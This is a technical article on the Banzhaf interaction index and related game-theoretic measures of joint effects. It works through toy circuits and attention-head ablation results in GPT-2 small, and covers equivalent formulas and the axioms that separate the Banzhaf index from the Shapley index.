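# The Banzhaf interaction index and other coalition weightings for joint effects

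## Ablation experiments as games and the joint effect of two components

The Banzhaf interaction index measures how two members of a group affect each other's contribution to a shared result. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players achieve together, and is based on an earlier measure of voting power. The players can also be parts of a neural network. Researchers who study the inside of these networks use indices of this family to find out whether two parts depend on each other or can substitute for each other.

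In an ablation experiment, a researcher disables one part of a trained model, runs the model again and measures how much worse it performs. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, that part is often an attention head, a small unit that moves information from one position in a text to another. Each head reads from a shared channel, the residual stream, and adds its output back for components in later layers to read, as Wang explains in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). Disabling an early head therefore changes what later heads receive, and the effect of disabling two heads together can differ a lot from the sum of their separate effects.

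### From a set of heads to a game

A cooperative game has a set of players and a rule that gives every possible group of them a number. In an ablation experiment, the players are the n components under study, for example n attention heads. A coalition is the set of components that the researcher keeps active in one run, with all the others ablated. The rule is the value function v, which gives each coalition the model's performance in that run. If N is the full set of components, v(N) is the score of the intact model, and v(∅) is the score with every component in N ablated. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) sets up a game of this kind with the units of a trained network as players. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) calls cooperative game theory the "de facto standard" for interpreting such models.

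Much of the work on attention heads uses one small task, indirect object identification. The prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The usual performance measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Most studies run the task on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 heads, because earlier researchers had worked out by hand which heads take part and what each does.

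The value function also depends on what replaces an ablated component, so two experiments that ablate the same components with different replacements are, strictly speaking, different games. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, list three options: zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, noise ablation draws a random substitute, and interchange ablation takes the output from a run on a slightly altered text that calls for a different answer. Mean ablation, another common choice, uses the component's average output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean replacement as different doses of an intervention. The choice affected results in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), where Gong, Lu and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone, then checked how well the ranking picked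 out eight heads known to serve as backups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, zero ablation scored 0.60 and mean ablation 0.75.

A game with n components has 2ⁿ coalitions. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, chose ten heads of GPT-2 and measured all 1,024 coalitions. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions, which is too many to measure.

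### Marginal contributions and second differences

The marginal contribution of component i is the change in performance when i joins a coalition T that does not contain it:

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

An ordinary single ablation measures this quantity with T set to all the other components. Other choices of T can give very different values. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) splits the heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 that form the known name-completion circuit and the 118 outside it. Ablating the outside heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. Whether the outside heads help or harm therefore depends on the state of the circuit, so no single number describes their contribution.

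For a pair of components i and j, the corresponding quantity is the second difference. Let T now be a coalition of the other components, called the context. The second difference of i and j in context T is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The first and third terms together are the marginal contribution of i when j is present, and the second and fourth, with their signs reversed, are the marginal contribution of i when j is absent. The second difference is the gap between the two, or how much the presence of j adds to the marginal contribution of i. Because the formula treats i and j alike, it also measures how much the presence of i adds to the marginal contribution of j. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, with each group of heads treated as one component, the second difference is 1.44 + 1.08 = 2.52.

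The expression predates its use on neural networks. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) trace it to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who averaged it over coalitions and called the result the "co-value" of two players.

### A gate with two interchangeable components

A circuit of three components shows how much the context matters. C is a gate that has to be active for anything to get through. A and B do the same job, and either one is enough. The model succeeds (v = 1) when the coalition contains C and at least one of A and B, and it fails (v = 0) otherwise. These are the eight values:

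| Components kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating one component at a time from the intact model is misleading for this circuit. Removing C causes a loss of 1, while removing A or B alone causes no loss, so A and B both look useless. Heimersheim and Nanda used a similar toy example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) to show that such experiments miss components joined by a logical OR. The toy circuit's combination of one OR gate and one AND gate is also realistic. Chen and colleagues found that in language models OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths for different functions that the task needs.

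Each pair has two contexts, since the third component is either kept or ablated:

| Pair | Context | Calculation | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C kept | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −1 |
| A and B | C ablated | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| A and C | B kept | 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 | 0 |
| A and C | B ablated | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 1 |

With the gate open, A and B are redundant, because once one is present, adding the other changes nothing. With the gate closed, neither has any effect, so their redundancy can't be observed. When B is absent, A and C have an effect only together. If B is present, C already works with B, so adding A makes no difference. The same holds for B and C, with the roles of A and B swapped.

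### Which sign means synergy

Throughout, v measures performance with components kept, so a positive second difference means synergy and a negative one means redundancy. Many ablation papers instead record damage, the drop in performance after a removal, and subtract the two separate damages from the joint damage. The result is the second difference in the context of all other components, with the sign reversed. Joint damage greater than the sum of the separate damages therefore means redundancy, because each component compensates for the loss of the other when only one is removed.

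Gong and colleagues report a clear case of redundancy in GPT-2 small. Three "name-mover" heads copy the right name into the answer, and eight backup heads take over when those three fail. The intact model has a logit difference of 2.57. Ablating the three primary heads lowers it by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven lowers it by 1.30, which is 0.72 more than the sum of the separate reductions. With each group treated as one component, the second difference of v is therefore −0.72, and the negative sign means the two groups are redundant.

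Gong and colleagues use the damage sign for their interaction terms, as do Vaidyanathan and colleagues for their pair terms. In the latter paper, the backup head L10H2 (layer 10, head 2) has an interaction of +0.26 with the name movers, because the effect of ablating it grows from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are ablated. Under the sign convention used here, that interaction is −0.26.

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, masked pairs of heads in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from a collider. For one pair, the joint damage was 0.732 and the separate damages summed to 2.244. They describe the difference of −1.512 as redundancy, arguing that each head partly compensates for the loss of the other. In terms of v, the second difference is +1.512, which is synergy, and the numbers do not look like compensation. At least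 one head must have caused damage of 1.122 or more by itself, so masking both hurt less than masking that head alone. If the heads were backups for each other, masking both would hurt more than masking either alone. The two heads do have very similar average outputs (a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the same direction), but similar outputs do not show that one head can replace the other.

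### One number per pair

Ranking pairs requires a single score for each, but the toy circuit gives two values per pair, one for each context. One solution is to use a single context, as studies do, often implicitly, when they remove two components from an otherwise intact model. In the toy circuit, this context reveals the redundancy of A and B but gives A and C a score of zero, even though A is useless without C.

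An interaction index instead takes a weighted average of the second differences over all contexts. The two standard versions differ only in their weights. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight. The Shapley interaction index, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, gives every context size the same total weight and divides it equally among the contexts of that size. In a circuit of three components, the two indices agree because there is one context of size zero and one of size one. Both score A and B at −1/2 and A and C at +1/2. With ten components, each pair has 256 contexts, in nine sizes from zero to eight, and the weights can differ greatly. The context with all eight other components kept has a weight of 1/256 under the Banzhaf index and 1/9 under the Shapley index, about 28 times as much. Most of the Banzhaf weight falls on the middle sizes because they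 have the most contexts, with 70 of the 256 containing exactly four other components.

Weighting all coalitions equally makes sense for measuring voting power, the problem it came from. Lionel Penrose proposed the underlying measure in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 to argue that the county board of Nassau County, New York, was unfair. The measure counts the coalitions in which a voter is decisive, meaning that the coalition wins with that voter and loses without. Banzhaf took the board's six voters to hold 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, with 16 needed to pass a measure. A measure therefore passed only if at least two of the three largest voters supported it, and their support was enough. The three smallest were never decisive, although they held 5 of the 30 votes. Counting every coalition once amounts to assuming that each of the other voters tosses a fair coin, and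 critics have objected that real voters don't behave this way. The same doubt applies to ablation, where equal weights put most of the emphasis on contexts with about half of the other components missing, and nobody normally runs the model in that condition.

Any average over contexts can also hide interactions that change sign. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of three players who decide by majority. For two of them, the second difference is +1 when the third is absent, since they then need each other to win, and −1 when the third is present, since either of them is then enough. The Banzhaf interaction index of the pair is therefore zero, the same as for two players who don't interact. Real heads show mixed signs too. Aghilar and colleagues recorded each pair's largest positive and largest negative second differences over all contexts. For the three pairs of name-mover heads, these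 averaged 0.272 and 0.165 in size, so that group shows both synergy and redundancy, depending on which other heads are active.

The values of v are also uncertain because they are estimated from a finite set of prompts. In Gong and colleagues' data, the intact logit difference had a standard deviation of 0.08 across four samples of prompts, and the logit difference after ablating the name movers had a standard deviation of 0.11. A second difference combines four such estimates, and an index combines many second differences. Anyone who ranks pairs of components therefore faces the questions of how much the ranking depends on the weights, and which weights preserve it when measuring the same coalitions again gives somewhat different values.

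## The Banzhaf interaction index and its equivalent formulas

For a pair of components i and j in a system of n, the Banzhaf interaction index is the plain average of the second differences over all 2^(n−2) contexts T:

I({i, j}) = 1/2^(n−2) × Σ_T [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)]

The definition extends to a set S of any size. In place of the second difference it uses a higher-order difference, which adds and subtracts the values of v for all the ways of adding members of S to the context:

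Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L)

Here |S| is the number of components in S. There are 2^(n−|S|) contexts without any member of S, and the index is again the plain average over them:

I(S) = 1/2^(n−|S|) × Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} Δ_S v(T)

For a single component, the difference is the marginal contribution and the index is the Banzhaf value, the measure of voting power that gives the family its name. For three components, the difference measures how much adding the third changes the second difference of the other two. In the circuit with the gate C and the interchangeable components A and B, the second difference of A and B falls from 0 to −1 when C is added, so the index of all three is −1. In the three-player majority game, a pair's second differences have opposite signs and cancel, so the pair's index is zero, but the index of the triple is −2, which reflects the change of sign.

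### From the co-value to the Banzhaf version

According to Marichal and Mathonet, Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda rediscovered Owen's co-value in 1993 and were the first to interpret it as a measure of interaction. The co-value averages over contexts with unequal weights and is the pair version of what is now called the Shapley interaction index.

Murofushi and Soneda worked on decisions with several criteria, such as choosing a car by price, safety and comfort. The "players" are the criteria, and v gives the importance of a group of criteria taken together. Two criteria can overlap or matter mainly in combination. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens (2000) remark in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* that practitioners often assumed their criteria were independent simply because they had no suitable tool for modelling interaction.

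Michel Grabisch then extended the pair index to sets of any size. Marc Roubens developed the parallel version with equal weights, based on the Banzhaf value, and presented it at a meeting on multicriteria decisions in Brussels in October 1996. Grabisch and Roubens published axioms for both indices in 1999. With Jean-Luc Marichal, they also worked out how to convert each index into several other descriptions of the same game. These conversions matter because papers often report Banzhaf interactions computed from a formula that looks nothing like an average of second differences.

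### Four group averages

The most direct rearrangement sorts all 2ⁿ coalitions into four equal groups, according to whether they contain both i and j, only i, only j, or neither. Each coalition appears exactly once in the sum of second differences, with a plus sign if it contains both or neither and a minus sign if it contains exactly one. The index is therefore

I({i, j}) = mean(both) − mean(only i) − mean(only j) + mean(neither)

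where each mean is the average performance in that group. In the circuit, half of the coalitions with both A and B succeed (the gate has to be present), as do half of those with only A and half of those with only B. None succeeds without either. The index of A and B is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = −1/2. For A and C, both coalitions that contain the pair succeed, neither coalition with only A does, and one of the two with only C does, because B may be there. The index is 1 − 0 − 1/2 + 0 = +1/2.

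This form keeps the score in the units of v, so if v is a logit difference, each pair score is in logits. It also shows that the same measurements can be used for every pair. With ten heads, each of the 1,024 coalitions enters all 45 pair scores, and only its sign depends on the pair.

Grabisch and colleagues also interpret the average as the expected second difference when the pair joins a random coalition of the other components, as in the coin-tossing model of voting power.

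### Discounted Möbius coefficients

The Möbius transform splits v into pieces, one for each set of components. The piece a(T) is v(T) minus the pieces of all smaller sets inside T. The value of a coalition S is then the sum of the pieces of all its subsets, including S itself: v(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} a(T).

Game theorists call the pieces dividends. The circuit has only three nonzero dividends. The sets {A, C} and {B, C} each have a dividend of 1, because each pair works but neither member works alone. The full set performs at 1, but the dividends of the two pairs it contains add up to 2, so its own dividend is −1.

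To get from dividends to the index, consider the second difference of i and j in a context T. A dividend that lacks i or j cancels out of the four terms. What survives is the sum of a(L ∪ {i, j}) over all subsets L of T. The dividend of i, j and k further components therefore counts only in contexts that contain all k of them, and these make up a fraction (1/2)^k of all contexts. Averaging gives

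I(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} (1/2)^(|T|−|S|) a(T)

The pair A and B has a dividend of 0. Adding half the full set's dividend of −1 gives an interaction index of 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. The pair A and C has a dividend of 1, so its index is 1 − 1/2 = +1/2.

This form is useful for tracing a score to its origin. The pair A and B has no dividend of its own, and its whole redundancy comes from a three-way effect that involves the gate. The formula also allows a quick comparison with the Shapley interaction index, for which Grabisch had found the discount 1/(k+1) in place of (1/2)^k:

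| Further components in the set (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf discount | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/256 |
| Shapley discount | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/9 |

The first two columns agree, so the two indices can differ on a pair only if some set of four or more components has a nonzero dividend. A circuit of three components has no such set, so the indices agree on every pair.

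Without the discount, the dividends sum to the second difference measured by a double ablation from the intact model. For A and B it is 0 − 1 = −1, and for A and C it is 1 − 1 = 0. Double ablation therefore counts the joint effects of larger groups in full, while the Banzhaf index halves a dividend once for each component beyond the pair.

### The slope of expected performance

Suppose that a researcher keeps each component at random, independently of the others, with probability x_i for component i. The expected performance is a function of these n probabilities:

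g(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_T v(T) × Π_{i ∈ T} x_i × Π_{i ∉ T} (1 − x_i)

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced g as the multilinear extension of a game. It extends v from the corners of a cube, where each component is definitely present or absent, to the interior, and it is linear in each variable. Written with dividends, it is the sum of a(T) × Π_{i ∈ T} x_i. The circuit has

g = x_A x_C + x_B x_C − x_A x_B x_C

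Because g is linear in x_i, its partial derivative with respect to x_i is exactly the expected performance with i present minus the expected performance with i absent. Differentiating again with respect to x_j gives the expected second difference of i and j in a random context. When every probability is 1/2, all contexts are equally likely, and the result is the Banzhaf interaction index:

I({i, j}) = ∂²g / ∂x_i ∂x_j at (1/2, …, 1/2)

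In the circuit, the mixed derivative for A and B is −x_C, which equals −1/2 at the centre of the cube. For A and C it is 1 − x_B, which equals +1/2 at the same point.

Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the Banzhaf value*, proved the version for single players and used it to approximate voting power in the US electoral college. In a game that large, a good approximation of g near the centre can replace a list of all coalitions. The proof by Grabisch and colleagues covers sets of any size. They also show that averaging the mixed derivative over the whole cube gives the same number as evaluating it at the centre. Drawing a separate keep probability for each component, uniformly between 0 and 1, therefore gives the same index as tossing fair coins.

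The derivative also shows how a score depends on the other components. The expression −x_C means that the redundancy of A and B grows in proportion to the probability that the gate is present. The derivative is the double ablation from the intact model when all probabilities are 1, the dividend of the pair when they are all 0, and the Banzhaf index when they are all 1/2.

### A rescaled Fourier coefficient

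Recent software for language models usually computes the index from a Fourier transform. The version for variables that are either on or off is the Walsh–Hadamard transform. It assigns a coefficient to every set T of components:

F(T) = 2^(−n) × Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| v(S)

The sum runs over all coalitions S. The term for S has a plus sign if S contains an even number of members of T and a minus sign otherwise.

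The conversion to the Banzhaf index takes two steps. First, the argument with the four groups works for sets of any size. In the average of the differences Δ_T v, every coalition S appears once, and its sign depends on how many members of T it lacks:

I(T) = 2^(|T|−n) × Σ_S (−1)^|T∖S| v(S)

Second, the number of members that S lacks is |T| minus the number that it contains, so the sign (−1)^|T∖S| equals (−1)^|T| × (−1)^|S∩T|. Moving the factor (−1)^|T| in front of the sum leaves the definition of F(T), multiplied by 2^|T|:

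I(T) = (−2)^|T| × F(T)

The factor is −2 for a single component, +4 for a pair and −8 for a triple. For A and B in the circuit, the successful coalitions {A, C} and {B, C} each count −1 and {A, B, C} counts +1, so F = −1/8 and the index is 4 × (−1/8) = −1/2. The complete set of values is:

| Set | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
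| Fourier coefficient F | 3/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 | −3/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Banzhaf index I | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for finding interactions among a language model's inputs, derives the same conversion from the Möbius form and adds that it reduces to −2F for single components. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a successor that needs fewer runs of the model, lists −2F(T) in its appendix as the Banzhaf interaction for a set of any size. That formula is correct only for single components. For a pair, it gives the wrong sign and half the correct magnitude, so A and B would score +1/4 and look synergistic, while A and C would score −1/4 and look redundant.

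The error contradicts another row in the same table, where the formula for a related index, Faith-Banzhaf, correctly becomes (−2)^|T| F(T) at the highest order. The error does not affect Butler and colleagues' main results on prediction and pruning, which use the Fourier coefficients directly. But anyone who copied the wrong entry into an analysis of attention heads would report every redundant pair as synergistic and vice versa.

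It can also be unclear whether S stands for the components that remain or those that the researcher removes. Swapping the two changes the sign of F(T) only when T has an odd number of members, so the pair conversion 4F holds under both conventions. *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2014) avoids the minus signs by coding a component as +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, which makes the conversion factor 2^|T|.

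The main advantage of the Fourier form is that its sign patterns are orthogonal, meaning that across all coalitions the pattern of one set is uncorrelated with that of any other. The variance of v over all coalitions is therefore the sum of F(T)² over all non-empty sets T, and each term is that set's share of the variance. In the circuit, the variance is 15/64. The gate alone accounts for 9/15 of it and each of the other six sets for 1/15, so the three pairs together account for a fifth. Orthogonality also helps when only some of the coalitions are available, and *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* both rely on this when they search for the few large coefficients.

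### The product term of a least-squares fit

A researcher could also approach the problem as a regression. Let x_i be 1 if component i is present and 0 if it is absent, and look for the quadratic formula that best predicts performance:

v ≈ c₀ + Σ_i c_i x_i + Σ_{i<j} c_ij x_i x_j

If "best" means minimizing the sum of squared errors over all 2ⁿ coalitions, weighted equally, then c_ij equals the Banzhaf interaction index of i and j.

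Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, studied this kind of approximation for formulas of any degree, where the degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in a term. They solved the linear and quadratic cases and showed that the coefficients of the best linear formula are the Banzhaf values. Grabisch and colleagues solved the problem for every degree and found that the best formula of degree k is the one with the same Banzhaf indices as v for all sets of up to k components. The index of a set S is the coefficient of the product of its variables in the best formula of degree |S|.

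This is because the Fourier patterns are orthogonal, so the best approximation of degree two keeps the patterns of sets with up to two members, at their original coefficients, and drops the rest. Among the patterns it keeps, only the pair's own pattern, (1 − 2x_i)(1 − 2x_j), contains the product x_i x_j. Expanding this pattern gives 4x_i x_j plus terms of lower degree, so the coefficient of the product is 4F({i, j}).

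The best quadratic formula for the circuit is

−1/8 + (x_A + x_B + x_C)/4 − x_A x_B/2 + x_A x_C/2 + x_B x_C/2

The coefficients of its product terms are the three pair scores. Its predictions are off by exactly 1/8 for all eight values. For example, it predicts 9/8 for the intact circuit and 7/8 for the coalition of A and C. It accounts for 14/15 of the variance, and the three-way effect accounts for the remaining 1/15.

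A pair score is therefore part of a summary of all ablations, in which the intact model gets no more weight than any other coalition. A quadratic formula could fit the many mid-sized coalitions well, and so fit well overall, while predicting the intact model badly. Someone who cares mostly about small departures from the intact model would give nearly complete coalitions more weight in the regression, and would get a different index.

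How much a quadratic formula leaves out depends on the task. Kang and colleagues masked parts of the input to language models and measured how much of the variation in output different fits could predict. On movie reviews of 8 to 15 words, a linear fit reached 84% and a quadratic fit 96%. When the model had to answer questions from 8 to 15 sentences of source text, the linear fit reached 38%, the quadratic 63%, the cubic 77% and the fourth-order fit 84%. These results are for interactions between inputs, and model components may behave differently. Even when the quadratic fit is poor, each pair score is still the exact average of its second differences. But for at least some pairs, the second difference then varies a lot from context to context, so the average can be far from the value in a particular context.

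Marichal and Mathonet (2014) show that the product coefficient stays the same if the regression includes only the two components of interest and their product. For A and C alone, the best formula is x_C/2 + x_A x_C/2, and the product term is again +1/2. Including other components as predictors does not change this coefficient, as long as all coalitions count equally. The lower-order coefficients do change, and that of x_C is 1/2 in this small regression, 1/4 in the full quadratic formula and 3/4 in the best linear one.

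### Faith-Banzhaf scores

The Banzhaf interaction index and the Faith-Banzhaf index differ only in this dependence of the lower terms on the rest of the formula. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) defines a "faithful" interaction index as the full set of coefficients in a regression of this kind, with products of up to ℓ components. The user chooses ℓ, the highest order. If all coalitions have equal weight, the coefficients are the Faith-Banzhaf scores, which are the same as those in the approximations that Hammer and Holzman studied.

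For sets of exactly ℓ components, the Faith-Banzhaf score equals the Banzhaf interaction index. Below that order the two generally differ. With dividends, the score of a set S with at most ℓ members is

a(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−|S|) × Σ C(|T|−|S|−1, ℓ−|S|) × (1/2)^(|T|−|S|) × a(T)

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain S and have more than ℓ members, and C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from m. The Fourier version, which Kang and colleagues derive, is easier to interpret. It is (−2)^|S| times the sum of F(T) over all sets T that contain S and have at most ℓ members. The Banzhaf interaction index uses only the first of these coefficients, F(S). When |S| = ℓ there are no others, so the two agree.

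The circuit shows how much the choice of ℓ can matter:

| Highest order ℓ | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last entry in each row is a Banzhaf index, as are the others of the same order. At order three, the formula can reproduce every value of v exactly, and the scores become the dividends. The redundancy of A and B then moves from their pair score to the score of the triple. Two researchers using the Faith-Banzhaf index on the same data could therefore disagree about whether A and B interact, because one fitted pairs and the other fitted triples.

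Order-two fits, which score single players and pairs, are common. For example, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* estimates order-two Faith-Banzhaf scores for CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a caption, with 60 to 72 image patches and words as the players. The pair scores it estimates are Banzhaf interaction indices, but the scores for single patches and words are not Banzhaf values and need a different interpretation.

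An example from Tsai and colleagues shows how much the single scores can differ between the two indices. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the result, and each pair subtracts p because the two may fail to cooperate. With p = 0.2, each person's Banzhaf value is about 0.01, because an average context contains five colleagues, and the five penalties of 0.2 cancel the 1 that the person adds. The Faith-Banzhaf score with ℓ = 2 is about 1.08 per person, because its formula has separate terms for the pair penalties. The pair score is about −0.21 under both indices. Tsai and colleagues prefer a single score near 1, and warn that a value near zero next to negative pair scores could suggest that working together only does harm. The Banzhaf value still correctly measures how much the result would change on average if one person joined a random group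 of the others.

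## Axioms that separate Banzhaf from Shapley interactions

The definitions of the two indices give no reason to prefer one set of weights to the other. Game theorists look for reasons by listing properties, called axioms, that a sensible score should have, then proving that only one score has them all. This lets them choose between weights by choosing between axioms, which are easier to argue about.

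### What the two indices share

*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Grabisch and Roubens, 1999) starts from three axioms that both indices satisfy. I(v, S) denotes the score of a set S under the value function v. The axioms assume that v(∅) = 0, which a researcher can always ensure by subtracting the fully ablated model's performance from every measurement.

Linearity means that I(αv + βw, S) = αI(v, S) + βI(w, S) for any two value functions v and w and any numbers α and β. Ablation studies usually average performance over many prompts, so by linearity a pair's score on the whole set is the average of its scores on the individual prompts.

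Symmetry means that scores don't depend on how the components are labelled. If π is any relabelling of the components and πv is the relabelled game, then I(πv, π(S)) = I(v, S). Interchangeable components such as A and B in the gate circuit therefore get equal scores.

The dummy axiom concerns a component i that adds the same amount to every coalition, so that v(T ∪ {i}) = v(T) + v({i}) for every T without i. Its own score must be I(v, {i}) = v({i}), and any larger set containing it must score zero. A component that never interacts therefore has zero interaction with every other component, but the converse is false, as the three-player majority game showed.

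Grabisch and Roubens proved that a score with these three properties must be a weighted sum of the differences Δ_S v(T), with weights that depend only on the sizes of S, T and N. Many choices of weights are still possible. For example, doubling every pair score gives a score that still satisfies all three properties.

### From single scores to pair scores

Their recursive axiom closes this gap by tying the score of a set to the scores of smaller sets. Pick any member j of S. The score of S must equal the score of the remaining members when j is always kept, minus their score when j is always ablated:

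I(v, S) = I(v with j kept, S∖{j}) − I(v with j ablated, S∖{j})

For A and C in the circuit, let j = C. When the gate C is kept, A is useful only if B is missing, so A's value is 1/2. When C is ablated, A's value is 0. The pair's interaction is 1/2 − 0 = +1/2. For A and B, the same calculation with j = B gives 0 − 1/2 = −1/2.

Given the recursive axiom, the scores of single components determine the scores of all larger groups. Banzhaf and Shapley interactions differ because of one axiom about single components.

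### Efficiency and 2-efficiency

For the Shapley index the remaining axiom is efficiency, which requires the single scores to add up to the performance of the intact model:

Σ_i I(v, {i}) = v(N)

For the Banzhaf index it is 2-efficiency, which goes back to Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*. Merge i and j into one player [ij], so that the researcher always keeps or ablates them together, and call the resulting game v[ij]. The merged player's score must be the sum of the two separate scores:

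I(v, {i}) + I(v, {j}) = I(v[ij], {[ij]})

The gate circuit shows that the two requirements conflict. Its Banzhaf values are already known, and the easiest way to find its Shapley values is to add the components one at a time in random order and note which one makes the model succeed. A does so in one of the six orders (C, A, B), B in one (C, B, A), and C in the other four.

| | A | B | C | Sum | A and B merged |
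|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

Merging A and B leaves two players, both necessary, and each is worth 1/2 under either value. Before the merger, the Banzhaf values of A and B also add up to 1/2, but the Banzhaf values of all three players add up to more than the model's performance of 1. The three Shapley values add up to 1, but those of A and B add up to only 1/3.

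Only equal weights are consistent with merging. In the sum of the two separate scores, the performance v(T ∪ {i}) appears with a plus sign where i joins T and with a minus sign where j joins T ∪ {i}. The merged game has no coalition that contains i without j, so these two terms must cancel. They cancel only if contexts of size |T| and |T| + 1 have the same weight, and this must hold for every size. In the circuit, the Shapley weights are 1/3 for the empty context, 1/6 for each context of size one and 1/3 for the context of size two, so the terms don't cancel.

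Later work found that 2-efficiency can characterize the Banzhaf value with fewer other axioms than Lehrer had assumed. Nowak (1997), in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, dropped the requirement that scores add when games add. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, then proved that the dummy axiom and 2-efficiency alone determine the Banzhaf value, without assuming symmetry either. The Shapley value also has a merging property, but a much weaker one. As Casajus points out, the sum of the players' scores stays the same when all players merge into one.

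### Sets that act only as a whole

The recursive axiom gives the right answer, but it is hard to see why anyone would require it in advance. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal (2006), in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, call it "tailor-made" and replace it with a condition about partnerships. A partnership is a set P whose members have no effect until all of them are present. For example, two attention heads form a partnership if the second can use only the first's output and that output has no other use. In any context T, the joint effect of a partnership is v(T ∪ P) − v(T), the marginal contribution of the whole set. The new axiom therefore requires a partnership's interaction score to equal the value of a single player that represents it.

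This is enough to derive the discounts that each index applies to the dividends. By linearity, we only need to consider games that produce 1 when every component in some set R is present and 0 otherwise. Let S be a subset of R, with k other components in R. S is a partnership in this game, so its score is the value of one player in a game where all k + 1 players must be present to produce 1.

In a game where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains both S, treated as one player, and k other players, and 0 otherwise, all k + 1 players are necessary. Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom make them share the 1 equally, so S scores 1/(k + 1). If 2-efficiency replaces efficiency, a merged player must be worth as much as the two players it replaces. Merging two of m necessary players leaves m − 1, so each of the m is worth half as much as each of the m − 1. A lone necessary player is worth 1, so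 each of k + 1 players is worth (1/2)^k. The sum of the dividends of all coalitions containing S is the Shapley interaction index when weighted by 1/(k + 1) and the Banzhaf interaction index when weighted by (1/2)^k.

Fujimoto and colleagues replace full linearity with additivity and some monotonicity conditions. The monotonicity conditions also ensure that no context gets a negative weight. They also consider another plausible axiom for partnerships, under which the score of the whole set is any member's value times a factor that depends only on the size of the set. Combined with 2-efficiency, this axiom again gives the Banzhaf interaction index. Combined with efficiency, it gives the chaining interaction index, which has the same single scores as Shapley but different pair scores. In the circuit, the chaining index scores A and B at −2/3 and A and C at +1/3, where the Shapley index gives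 −1/2 and +1/2. This weakens the case for the Shapley interaction index a little, because someone who insists on efficiency still has to choose how to extend it to pairs.

### Must the scores add up to total performance?

Efficiency makes sense when the scores are shares of a total. In *An axiomatisation of the Banzhaf value and interaction index for multichoice games*, Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018) compare it to dividing a cake with no waste. They argue that it makes no sense for voting or for decisions with several criteria, where nothing is being divided and the aim is to find out how often a voter or criterion is decisive. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) similarly treat scores that don't add up to the total as a problem only in specific contexts, such as when the goal is to distribute that total.

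*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) takes the opposite side for explanations of machine-learning models. It argues that most of the axiomatic case for Shapley values offers little justification in this field, but keeps efficiency as the critical property because efficiency ties the scores to the quantity the user wants explained. That is a good argument for reporting that a head accounts for 20% of a logit difference, but much less persuasive for finding out which heads back each other up.

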